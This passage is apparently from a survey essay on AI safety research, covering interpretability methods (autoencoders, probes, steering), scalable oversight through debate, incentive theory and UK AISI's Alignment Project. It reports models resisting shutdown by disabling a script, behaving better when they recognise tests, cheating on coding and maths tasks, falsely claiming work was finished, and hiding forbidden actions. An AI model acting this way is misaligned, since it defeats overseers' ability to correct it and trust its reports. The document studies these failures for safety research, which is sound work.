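pairs, so a thousand neurons could represent almost half a million concepts this way. The drawback is that a cat on a chair activates all three neurons, and so does a cat eating bread. The code works only if few concepts are active at once.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to undo this packing. It turns a list of activations, a, into a much longer list, f, in which nearly every entry is zero and none is negative. It then tries to rebuild the original activations from f. If â is the rebuilt version, training minimises

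|a − â|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The term before the plus sign penalises mistakes in rebuilding *a*, the term after it penalises using many entries at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers look at the passages that make an entry active and name the entry if they can see what the passages have in common. They call these entries features. In 2024 Anthropic found a feature in its model Claude 3 Sonnet that was active when the input mentioned or showed the Golden Gate Bridge.

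A probe is much simpler. Suppose a model has three neurons, and their average activations on text about cats are 0.8, 0 and 0.35. To check new text, a researcher multiplies each of its activations by the matching average and adds the results. Activations of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.4 score 0.86, so the text is probably about cats, while activations of 0.1, 0.9 and 0 score only 0.08. Real probes are also trained on text about other things. Someone has to choose the concept and collect examples before training a probe, whereas an autoencoder can find concepts nobody was looking for.

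Researchers can also change a model's activations, a technique called steering. If v is the direction for a concept, they replace the activation a with a + αv while the model is running. A positive α strengthens the concept and a negative one weakens it. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024) describes what happened when the company strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. When asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

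### One method for a whole subfield

Many researchers hoped that autoencoders would lead to a complete description of a network. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* sets out the assumptions behind this hope. If a network computes only by operating on features, and each feature stands for a concept people can understand, a large enough catalogue of features describes everything the network does. An engineer could then look up the features that produce dishonest answers and remove them. Astral Codex Ten reports that tens of millions of dollars went into the field.

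The hope also influenced what researchers regarded as an open problem. In a note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes its interpretability research, Chris Olah recalled that a year earlier he would have listed superposition first among the main open problems, perhaps followed by the difficulty of getting from understanding parts of a very large model to understanding the whole. Both are obstacles to reverse-engineering. Someone worried that a chatbot lied to customers would have no reason to mention superposition unless she already planned to reverse-engineer the network.

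By the two-way test, mechanistic interpretability was defined by its method. Reverse-engineering a model of proteins counted as part of the field even if it had nothing to do with safety, while reading a chatbot's written reasoning to find out why it lied did not. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's aim more broadly, as understanding the mechanisms behind neural networks' capabilities in order to achieve concrete scientific and engineering goals. Its co-authors included Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, whose teams both changed direction within two years.

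### A goal, a proxy task and the simplest method

In December 2025, Nanda's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering. It wanted to work directly on problems that matter for the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do).

The team advises researchers to begin with a "North Star", a goal that would clearly help if they reached it. Such goals usually concern future models and cannot be tested directly, so researchers choose a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that should indicate progress towards the goal. If success on the task would not make them more confident about the goal, they should choose another task.

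Suppose a researcher worries that future models will behave well only when they detect a test. Her goal is to evaluate such a model reliably. Her proxy task might be to suppress a current model's detection of tests and see whether its behaviour changes. She should try the simplest methods first, such as rewording the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, training a probe or steering the model, and invent something complicated only if these fail.

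The team also allows projects that start from curiosity, but wants them to have a time limit. It often aims to find out within two weeks whether an idea is working. After that, researchers should show that their insight helps with some task, even one they chose afterwards. The task can be a prediction, such as the effect of changing one part of the model. If they find no such task, the team suggests extending the project no more than once.

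The team considers the result broader than mechanistic interpretability and doesn't think the name matters. It wants people with interpretability skills to use them on important problems where they have a comparative advantage. The team used to limit itself to work that both examined a model's internals and aimed to understand the model, but it now accepts work that does either. For example, steering a model during a test uses its internals without explaining much, while reading its written reasoning can explain its behaviour without touching the internals.

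The team's work is still defined by both its method and its aim, as safety engineering is. Lobbying for a law might make AI safer, but it would not be a project for this team because it uses a different method. Nor would using the same tools to learn biology from a model of proteins, since the aim is different.

### What went wrong with sparse autoencoders

The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It measured progress mainly by how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt a model's activations with a given number of active features, and it found designs that scored better. But nobody could say what a better score meant. If whatever distinguishes a deceptive answer accounts for 0.1% of the variation in a model's activations, an autoencoder that reproduces 99% of the variation could miss it completely, while one that reproduces 95% could catch it.

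Other researchers trained autoencoders on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. They concluded that the usual summary measures often can't show whether an autoencoder has found anything complex that a network learned.

Nanda's team learned much more from practical tasks. The team had predicted that a probe built from a few autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders also did poorly at helping models forget dangerous knowledge. They may have done better at detecting personal information in one study, but even there they were outperformed on English-only data.

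Autoencoders were more useful when researchers didn't know what they were looking for. Researchers used them to find, for example, that models have features representing whether the model knows facts about a person or place. Autoencoders also helped researchers uncover a goal that colleagues had secretly trained into a model. The team concluded that autoencoders are good for discovery, but that researchers who already know what they want to study should build a dataset of examples instead. It gave autoencoders lower priority because they did not seem useful enough to justify so much of the field's effort.

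This is good evidence that the team measured the wrong thing, but weaker evidence against reverse-engineering in general, because someone could build a different tool for the same purpose. The team says it can't rule out success with more time and investment.

### Two investigations of strange behaviour

Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its usual tests found an unexpectedly low misbehaviour rate of 0%. The model had also become much better at recognising that it was being tested. Lindsey's team found a direction in its activations associated with this recognition and subtracted it while the model ran. This only partly suppressed the recognition, but measured misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Better test scenarios might also have helped, but they were hard to produce because the model could recognise text written by another AI.

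Nanda and colleagues consider this a clear success for their approach. The researchers had an urgent problem and solved part of it with simple steering. Autoencoder features did no better, even though people had worked on them for years, partly to find cleaner directions for concepts.

The direction that Anthropic subtracted may have contained more than recognition of tests, and removing the rest may have caused some of the misbehaviour behind the 8% figure. Nanda's team doubts that this happened but thinks researchers should check for it, which they can do by subtracting other directions of the same size and seeing whether misbehaviour also rises. The tests were also artificial, so the result doesn't mean that the model misbehaves 8% of the time in ordinary use.

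The other investigation began with an apparent case of Google's own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, resisting shutdown. The model was solving maths problems on a computer and had to run a command to get each new one. A message warned that the computer would shut down after the model next requested a problem, before it had finished them all. The model could prevent this by disabling a script, and sometimes it did, occasionally even after being directly asked to allow the shutdown.

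Nanda's team read Gemini's written reasoning and found, without needing to examine any neurons, that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. It could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown, and it sometimes put the problems first. When the team changed the prompt to say that allowing the shutdown came before everything else, the model always complied.

The explanation may not apply to other models. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt. Nanda's team could not investigate those models because OpenAI does not publish their weights. A model that disables its off switch because it is confused is still a safety problem, though clearer instructions may fix it.

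### Curiosity and small improvements

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that this way of choosing projects steers people away from important science, which he thinks usually comes from open-ended curiosity. Newton could not have said in advance how understanding mechanics would change the world, let alone promised results within ten years. Ngo considered pragmatic interpretability more principled than much other safety research, but he feared that a generation of researchers had stopped trying to solve the central problem and that newcomers would never learn that anyone had tried.

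Rohin Shah, a colleague of Nanda's who had influenced the new approach, replied that some people do believe a series of modest improvements can greatly reduce the risk. He thought that the vast majority of progress happens this way. Another participant pointed out that curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that now worries safety researchers. Ngo answered that early AI researchers had wanted to understand cognition, and that the field set that goal aside when it began building ever larger networks to improve measurable results. He admitted that it is easy to fit such a story to events afterwards.

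The example of Newton leaves out all the curious people who discovered nothing. Shah's claim about the world's progress is also hard to test. Both may be right about part of the field, since the value of another researcher depends on how many are already there. Suppose success at reverse-engineering would be worth 1,000, and each researcher independently has a 2% chance of achieving it. When k people are already trying, one more adds

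1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98ᵏ

This is 20 for the first researcher but about 2.7 for someone who joins a hundred others. If the same person could produce 4 on a pragmatic project, reverse-engineering is the better choice until about 80 people are working on it.

The numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Nanda and colleagues accept that the greatest insights may come from undirected research, and they want some of the field to keep doing it. They think too many interpretability researchers choose this kind of work because they enjoy it. But they also say it is hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering in particular is overcrowded, so their advice to the next researcher is partly a guess.

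### How far to trust a proxy

A proxy task can mislead people who work on it for too long. Nanda's team gives the example of a lie detector that recognises only open admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. Such a detector could score very well on a benchmark and still miss a model that deceives people carefully. The Fields medallists made a similar complaint when companies treated famous problems in mathematics as a benchmark. The team therefore tells researchers to keep asking how their task differs from their goal, and to change the task when it no longer serves that goal.

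OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* compares how models behave in tests and in real use. It found that models that often reason about what a test is looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in similar tests, the opposite of what many people would expect. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests were some help in comparing models, but they gave the wrong rate of misbehaviour.

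Lindsey relied less on tasks while doing research. His team would start with an interesting question or a strange behaviour and try features, probes and steering until it understood what was happening. It used an objective task only after that, as a check, and Lindsey was wary of concentrating too much on tasks any earlier. Nanda's team agrees that this worked unusually well for Lindsey's five-person group but doubts that most researchers could do without stricter limits. One group's success isn't enough evidence to settle whether they could.

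Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the ambitious goal by comparing it to giving programmers a proper debugger. A programmer can find many faults by printing a few values, but a debugger lets her follow what the program is doing. Similarly, two explanations of a model's behaviour may predict the same outputs in every test anyone has tried, and only the model's internal workings would distinguish them. Gao and his colleagues trained small models in which most connections were zero, and found much simpler circuits (groups of connected parts that carry out a task) in them than in ordinary models. These models need far more computing power than ordinary models of the same ability, so it is unclear whether the approach can work for the systems people use.

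Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thought the field should never have devoted so much effort to the method. In 2021 he had left interpretability out of a list of research problems in machine learning safety. When Nanda's team changed course, he said the disappointing outcome had been entirely foreseeable and blamed a culture of "genius worship". He has also argued that large networks are complex systems, like the weather, which people can't explain neatly in terms of small parts.

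Hendrycks deserves some credit for taking this position years earlier, though his early stance would be stronger evidence if he had predicted which practical tasks autoencoders would fail at. The research he criticised also produced some useful tools, and interpretability researchers found the problem with Sonnet 4.5's tests. To show that the field was overfunded, someone would have to compare these benefits with what the same people and money could have done elsewhere.

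### Neurons with one main job

On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability startup Goodfire, published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argued that most neurons have understandable functions, so researchers can study them without first untangling them. Cammarata had earlier helped to popularise the idea of superposition, and according to Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, he once stopped working on interpretability feeling pessimistic about it.

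He started by looking again at the neuron for cats and cars, which both have a pointed, V-shaped outline. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and foxes' faces, while rounded shapes push it the other way. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it responds to pool tables but not to the face of a dobermann. These extra cases matter because an imaginative person can find something in common between almost any two pictures, so an explanation is much more convincing if it also predicts what else will activate the neuron and what will not.

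Cammarata thinks many other neurons look confusing because of what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and then comes to detect related ones. One neuron in a language model detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another responded to "pr", some coded web addresses and some Bengali. He decoded the addresses and found that they contained words beginning with "pr".

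His main figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a large model whose weights are public. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes his estimate that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A neuron in this model can output a positive or a negative number, and a pole is apparently one of these two sides. If so, counting poles makes the model look easier to interpret than counting neurons would. A neuron that responds positively to recipes and negatively to tax law would count as two poles with one main job each, although the two jobs are unrelated. If 90% of poles had one main job and the two poles of each neuron were independent, only 81% of neurons would have one main job on each side.

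In 2023 Cammarata and others at OpenAI had reported success with only 1.7% of the neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. People quickly compared this with the new 90%, but the tests were different. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the old figure counts neurons for which GPT-4 could write a short explanation that captured more than half of the variation in their activity. A neuron with one clear function could fail because GPT-4 described it badly. In an easier test that Anthropic had used in 2022, summarised in *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a neuron passed if a person could quickly think of a clear explanation for it.

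| Audit | Test | Share that passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's ordinary models, 2022 | A person quickly finds a clear explanation | 35% of neurons |
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | GPT-4's explanation captures over half of the variation | 1.7% of neurons |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | One main meaning, in Cammarata's judgement | About 70% of 500 neurons |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | One main job, in Cammarata's judgement | About 90% of poles |

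Only the two audits of GPT-2 XL concern the same model. In a random sample of 500 neurons, sampling error would usually shift the 70% by no more than about four percentage points. The larger uncertainty is whether other people would agree with Cammarata about what counts as one meaning. He could test this by asking several researchers to judge the same neurons independently. In Anthropic's audit, changing the model's design raised the share from 35% to 60%, which supports his view that the clarity of neurons varies between kinds of model.

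### What the critics accept

Most critics accept that more neurons have a central concept than researchers had believed. Mowshowitz calls Cammarata's work solid but says it doesn't amount to a jump from 1.7% to 90% and leaves interpretability far from solved. Nanda found it interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture". He thinks Cammarata's idea of a neuron with one meaning is too loose, and that several of Cammarata's examples still have unrelated meanings.

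Nanda's more important objection is that people could understand many neurons without understanding what a model will do. Hindustan Times reports the example of a neuron for pointed objects, which might be part of a plan to take over the world when a neuron for socks is also active. A safety engineer needs to know what the combination does, and labels for individual neurons won't explain that.

We can get a rough idea of the difficulty from the audit's own figures. Suppose a behaviour depends on 20 poles. If each has a 90% chance of having one clear job, and the chances are independent, the chance that all 20 do is

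0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

If poles with two related jobs also count, the figure for each rises to 97%, and the chance for all 20 to about 54%. Even then, someone has to work out how they interact. Cammarata expects the work to get easier over time, because each explanation limits what its neighbours could mean, as in a crossword. If he is right, the chances are not independent and these figures are too low. But he calls his essay a working hypothesis, and nobody has yet completed such a map for a large model.

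The result gives some support to people who wanted more patience with reverse-engineering. Cammarata spent many months studying neurons, and his change of mind began with an image he had seen hundreds of times. A researcher with two weeks to find a useful task might have dropped the question. But someone equally patient might have failed in 2020, because Cammarata had modern AI tools to help him, and larger models seem to have narrower neurons that are easier to recognise. Patience with sparse autoencoders looks less wise, because if Cammarata is right, researchers spent years improving a tool to untangle neurons that were mostly not tangled.

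The new approach still has to prove useful by the standard that Nanda's team proposed. Researchers could test it by training a model to have a secret goal and asking people who don't know the goal to find it. Some could study neurons, and others could use probes or question the model.

Another new method has already passed a test of this sort. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe activations in ordinary language and another to rebuild the activations from the description. Training rewarded the system only for rebuilding activations accurately, the same kind of measure that had misled people about sparse autoencoders. But the researchers also gave the descriptions to AI agents investigating a model with deliberately bad behaviour, and these agents did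 better than agents without them. They also used the descriptions on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where it had recognised a test without saying so.

Goodfire has also been working on practical problems, and in November it showed that probes could make models less likely to cheat during training. *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, by Booth, describes an experiment in which models solved maths puzzles and had a file of answers that they were not supposed to open. Ordinary training taught them to open it almost every time. Goodfire says that using a probe to penalise cheating sharply reduces it. The models were about one three-hundredth the size of the leading ones. With enough training, a model might also learn to cheat in a way that the probe doesn't detect, so a probe that worked well at first could become a poor measure of cheating.

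### Anthropic's new priorities

Seven weeks after Cammarata's essay, Anthropic announced that it had also moved away from its old programme. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team had mainly tried to fully understand networks by breaking them into understandable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year, it had given more attention to research that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It would continue some basic science, including research on how models generalise from their training.

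One reason was the demand for investigations. AI systems, including Claude, had attacked real computer systems and tried to hide actions they were not allowed to take. Anthropic needed to find out why and explain it to the public. The answer often depends on what was happening inside the model when it acted, so these were natural problems for Lindsey's team.

This shows what the team thinks is most urgent, but it is limited evidence against reverse-engineering. A company that has to explain a recent incident has good reason to prefer quick results, even if slower research would eventually succeed. Anthropic and DeepMind employ many of the best-known people in the field, so if both move in this direction, somebody else may need to fund the long projects that Ngo and Gao want.

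Lindsey's other main reason complicates the advice to try the simplest method first. In 2025, reading Gemini's written reasoning was enough to explain its behaviour. But Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. If a future model resists shutdown without writing down why, researchers can still begin by changing the prompt. If that doesn't work, they will need probes or other ways of reading its activations, which will have to be developed beforehand.

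## Bringing other disciplines' tools to AI safety problems

Nanda's and Lindsey's teams now choose a safety problem first, but they mostly choose problems that people with their skills can make progress on. Some researchers in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, think that nearly the whole field chooses problems this way and that the central problems need people trained in other fields. Before those people can help, somebody has to restate the problems in terms they know, and a restatement usually leaves out part of the problem.

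### Whether researchers avoid the central problems

John Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, accused most of his colleagues of searching under the streetlight. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. A researcher who takes on a hard problem usually has nothing to show for it, so she gives up or loses her funding. One who takes on an easier problem gets results and carries on.
2. Funders can see whether someone is making progress on something, but they can hardly measure how much it helps humanity survive. The field therefore fills up with people working on easier problems.
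3. Researchers also flinch from problems that offer no obvious starting point, and find reasons afterwards for working on something else.
4. The easier problems are not the ones that stand in the way of safe superintelligence.
5. People with about as much technical knowledge as a postdoctoral physicist can find starting points on the hard problems, so the field should recruit them and let them form a mostly separate community.

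The first two steps could have a large effect. Suppose 100 people start on easier problems and 100 on hard ones, and funders renew only the grants of people with visible results. If 60% of the people on easier problems and 5% of those on hard ones have such results at each renewal, then after two renewals 36 people remain on the easier problems and probably nobody on the hard ones.

The outcome would be the same if the easier problems were the right ones to work on, as Wentworth admits. His case therefore depends on the fourth step, which he mostly takes for granted. He refers readers to his own earlier posts and to one by Nate Soares, who expects an AI system's abilities to become general quite suddenly and thinks its good behaviour may not carry over when they do.

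Gao, the OpenAI researcher who compared interpretability to a debugger, replied that tractable work can accumulate. Many language specialists dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern matching, and many academics disliked GPT-2, an early language model, but scaling such models up led to today's systems. Wentworth accepted that progress on a hard problem need not look like a direct attack on it. He thought interpretability might be on track if the field had about ten times as long as he expected. But he thought people could see that much other work led nowhere, because it would stop being relevant once other parts of the problem changed.

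Other critics pointed out that theorists disagree about which problems are central. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, listed 27 points on which he and Yudkowsky differed. If most theorists' lists of central problems are wrong, a researcher who works only on what they think is the central problem may spend years on the wrong one. A later reviewer of Wentworth's post said that much of what Wentworth condemns is researchers correctly prioritising tractable problems.

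There is little evidence for the fifth step. Wentworth relies on his impression of people he met, particularly at one theory conference. He blames recruitment through university clubs, but only about a fifth of the participants in recent rounds of MATS, a large training programme for the field, were undergraduates. His reason for wanting physicists is more persuasive. They know a lot of applied mathematics, so they are more likely to notice when a tool from another field fits a problem. This could be true of some safety problems even if he is wrong about the field as a whole.

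### Supervising work that nobody can check

Researchers from several disciplines have worked on the problem of how to reward an AI system for good work when the person judging it can't recognise good work. Suppose an AI system writes a 100,000-line program to run a power grid. The engineer who has to approve it can't tell by reading it whether it is safe. If the company trains the system on her approval, the system may learn to write programs that look safe to her, whether or not they are.

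Complexity theorists study how much computation different problems need. They have known for decades that a weak computer can check answers it could never find by itself by querying a powerful but untrusted computer, in what they call an interactive proof. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a related method called debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge.

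Suppose two debaters disagree about the total of 1,048,576 payments. The judge asks each debater for the totals of the first half and the second half. Since their totals differ, they must disagree about at least one half, so she picks that half and asks again. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single payment, which she looks up to find out which debater is being dishonest. In theory, if both debaters play as well as possible, a judge with limited time can settle questions that she probably couldn't settle from any written proof she had time to read.

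The honest debater wins this game because it knows the total of every half. But in an argument about a power grid, a dishonest debater could present a long chain of steps with a flaw that neither side can find. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a version in which one system, the prover, breaks its answer into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability without having to find the flaw. The prover can then challenge an estimate, and they break that claim down the same way.

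Their guarantee requires the argument to be stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities don't change the conclusion much. Long chains of steps are not stable. If a conclusion needs 1,000 independent steps and each has a 99.9% chance of being right, the conclusion has a 37% chance. At 99.8% per step, its chance falls to 14%. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of a research agenda from Britain's AI Security Institute, lists other gaps. For example, the estimator needs more computing power than the prover by a certain factor, and the proof that a suitable estimator exists relies on an exponential-time algorithm.

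The restatement also leaves out most of what is difficult about human judges. The judge in the payments example reads the last number correctly, but an engineer may make the same mistake every time. A guarantee that allows a few failures may not be very reassuring either because, as UK AISI points out, learning theory normally treats such failures as random, but a sufficiently advanced AI system might control where they occur.

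### The engineer as an employer

An economist would call the engineer a principal and the AI system an agent. She can't observe how carefully it works, so she has to reward results. If careful work costs the agent c and raises the chance of a good result from q to p, a bonus of b makes care worthwhile only if

b(p − q) ≥ c

Suppose a human contractor values the extra effort of working carefully at £300. If care raises his chance of passing an inspection from 60% to 90%, a £1,000 bonus for passing is enough. If the inspector can barely recognise careful work, so that care raises the chance only from 89% to 90%, the bonus has to be £30,000. If she can't recognise it at all, no bonus will work. Larger rewards are therefore a poor substitute for better inspection.

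UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* poses a harder version for economists, in which the principal doesn't know everything the agent could do. Gabriel Carroll showed in 2015 that the principal should then pay the agent a fixed share of what it produces. Suppose the share is half, and the principal knows of one plan that produces £100 and costs the agent £20, leaving it with £30. The agent will prefer another plan only if that also leaves it with at least £30. Such a plan must produce at least £60, so the principal also keeps at least £30.

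Carroll's result assumes that the agent can't do anything that would severely harm the principal. Suppose the agent finds a free plan that makes £200 99 times out of 100 and loses £1 million the other time. If the agent gets half the gains and bears none of the losses, it expects to make £99 and chooses the plan, while the principal loses about £9,900 on average. UK AISI asks economists to find the best arrangement when such plans exist, given that restricting the agent more tightly also makes it less useful.

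Economists usually take the agent's aims as given, but training can change an AI system's aims. A system that knows it is in training may behave well only to avoid being changed, and ordinary contract theory doesn't cover an employer who can edit what an employee wants. The basic worry about rewarding visible results is realistic, though. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which companies gave their models impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished.

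### How human judges err

Psychologists can study the people who rate, use and audit AI systems. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* lists questions for them, such as whether it helps to give more weight to confident raters, let raters discuss their answers or allow them more time. It also covers whether people ignore an AI assistant's advice or follow it uncritically, and how to keep auditors alert when nearly everything they review is fine.

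Pooling judgements works only under certain conditions. Suppose five raters judge each program independently and each is right 70% of the time. The majority will be right about 84% of the time. But on programs with a kind of flaw that most people misread, each rater may be right only 40% of the time. The majority will then be right about 32% of the time, and adding raters will lower that figure further.

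An AI system trained on people's approval may produce more programs that look correct but aren't. Psychologists normally study the errors people make when answering questions someone else chose, rather than the errors they make when judging answers a system has learned to make convincing. Psychologists also need to know the right answers to measure errors, and nobody knows them for the most important safety questions.

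Several experiments have combined the complexity theorists' method with the psychologists'. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues asked people to judge answers to questions about long stories they had not read. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between two people who had read the story, and 74% of the time after talking to one reader, who might be defending the wrong answer. A year later, Akbir Khan and colleagues used AI debaters, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. According to UK AISI, earlier experiments at OpenAI found that dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language or arguments whose flaws were hard to find.

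These judges lacked a text, whereas the engineer has the whole program but can't understand it. In 2024 Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested both situations, using weaker AI models as judges. When the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, the judge did clearly better with debate than when answering alone. On other tasks, such as mathematics, the results were mixed. So there is good evidence that debate can pass on hidden information to a judge, but much less evidence that it can make up for a judge's lack of skill.

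### How much outsiders already contribute

Researchers who had never heard of alignment may have been helping with it for years. Leech (2020), in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, tried to estimate how much. At the time, 94 people had posted on the Alignment Forum, the field's main discussion site, since late 2018, and Leech knew of 37 of them who worked on safety full time. Universities employed somewhere between 84,000 and 103,000 AI researchers. Leech estimated the share of their work that was relevant as

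(C × a × l) + (S × l)

where C is the share of research on making AI more capable and S is the share on making current systems safe. The overlap a is the share of capabilities research that also helps with current safety, and l is the share of current safety research that also helps with far more advanced systems.

Suppose C is 80%, S is 5%, and both a and l are 10%. Then 1.3% of the work is relevant, equivalent to 1,170 people out of 90,000. Leech assumed that such work was 80% less effective than work aimed directly at the problem, which leaves the equivalent of 234 people. These inputs are invented, and the result is very sensitive to them, falling to about 23 people if l is 1%. Leech had low confidence in the specific estimates and claimed only that the academic contribution was probably of the same order as the safety community's.

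Buck Shlegeris, an alignment researcher, replied to Leech that the core problems probably need focused attention, and guessed that the safety community did about 70% of the work by value. If that community had 100 people, the 1,170 academics would contribute as much as about 43 of its members, a discount of 96% per academic. Shlegeris also noted that Leech had listed nine academic contributions from two decades, and named two from the safety community in a single year that seemed more significant. Another commenter compared Leech's argument to saying that animal welfare is not neglected because so many academics study animals.

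A single discount for all academic work was probably a mistake. Later in 2020 Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, rated ten research areas by how much each would help humanity survive advanced AI. He gave interpretability and accountability 8 out of 10, fairness 6, and learning people's preferences and coping with unfamiliar data 1 each. Agent foundations, the theoretical work closest to Wentworth's, got 3 for direct help but 8 for what it teaches researchers. These were one person's opinions, but they show how two people looking at different parts of a university could reach opposite conclusions about academia.

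Leech also expected universities to take up more safety work. Silva and Oduro's count of conference papers suggests that they did, although companies also publish at those conferences. The more recent complaint is that the safety community makes too little use of outsiders. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a community whose members often live, work and publish among themselves, with funding from a few donors. One of those donors, Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder.

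The article says that ideas in the field get too little scrutiny as a result, and that researchers crowd into a few topics. Specialists in language processing complain, for instance, that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability "reinvent" methods that already exist. When David Krueger, an AI professor, asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places, they said they were busy, didn't know how to write such papers, and already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

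Working among friends is faster than going through peer review. Even a quick conference takes about three months to publish a paper, and computer science reviewers are often overworked. Transformer's evidence consists of interviews and examples, which don't measure whether insular groups make more mistakes. But reinvention clearly wastes effort, because people who don't read another field's papers end up developing tools they could have borrowed.

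### The Alignment Project

UK AISI's agenda is the most systematic attempt so far to translate AI safety problems into other disciplines' terms in advance. The institute wrote it for the Alignment Project, a fund it launched with partners in July 2025. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* states two general problems, which are how to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions even if they try to, and how to design systems that don't try. The agenda divides the work by discipline. Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* says the disciplines are ordered from the most theoretical, such as cryptography, to the most empirical.

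The pages for each discipline explain a problem and why it matters, break it into smaller questions and recommend reading. One question for complexity theorists is whether they can reduce the computing power the estimator needs in the new form of debate, or prove that nobody can. A theorist could start on this without any opinion about superintelligence, just as a student could study Amodei and colleagues' cleaning robot.

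The Alignment Project concentrated on areas it thought the safety community underrated. But UK AISI acknowledges that many of its questions are about supervision and debate, and that it has not yet described other areas in as much detail. Irving, who helped invent debate, works at the institute. The emphasis may therefore partly reflect the tools its staff know best, even though the agenda starts from problems.

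According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund's first round attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. In February 2026 the fund, which had grown to £27 million, announced 60 awards. At least some outsiders therefore seem willing to work on alignment if somebody explains the problems and pays them, although many applicants may already have been in the field. The fund also offers help that people who translate between disciplines usually get little credit for: staff helped shortlisted applicants plan their projects, and successful applicants can discuss their work with an alignment researcher.

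Two of the grants fund work on ideas from earlier in this section. Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues are applying the economics of incentives and information to AI systems. One of their questions is whether designers could influence a system's behaviour by choosing what it remembers and forgets, which an employer can't do with staff. Eva Silverstein, a theoretical physicist at Stanford, and Surya Ganguli are working on a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. If it works on large models, developers could better predict what kind of model they will get. Wentworth wanted physicists to join the field, and this project will provide a little evidence about whether they help.

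The projects are less than a year old, so it is too early to judge them by their results. The fund may struggle to keep outsiders' attention. UK AISI said in February that applications for another round would open in the summer, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely. The institute still expects to offer other academic grants. An economist who spent months learning about alignment for a rejected proposal may not continue without the prospect of another round.

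### What AI research agents change

AI systems could do some of this translation. Spielman learned that his work on networks might solve the Kadison–Singer problem only because a colleague happened to notice the resemblance. An AI system that has read the literature in both fields might notice such a resemblance, and could try one field's tool on the other's problem with little effort.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested how well AI agents can find and apply methods when success is easy to measure. They chose ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read a survey of earlier research, proposed ways to train a small model, tried them and shared the results. On each test, the agents' score was the share of the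 possible improvement they achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of three to five such scores, which neglecting any one test lowers more than it would lower an ordinary average. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43.

Anthropic reports that the best methods achieved between 26% and 96% of the possible improvement and also helped on tests that the agents had not seen. They beat the best ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The comparison was uneven because the researchers could not try out and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But the agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the researchers.

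According to Anthropic's summary, the fixes did not degrade the models' general abilities. But in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, another version of the report, Chen, Wen and Kirchner write that scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, in five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The check for lost abilities passed these methods because it could not reliably detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

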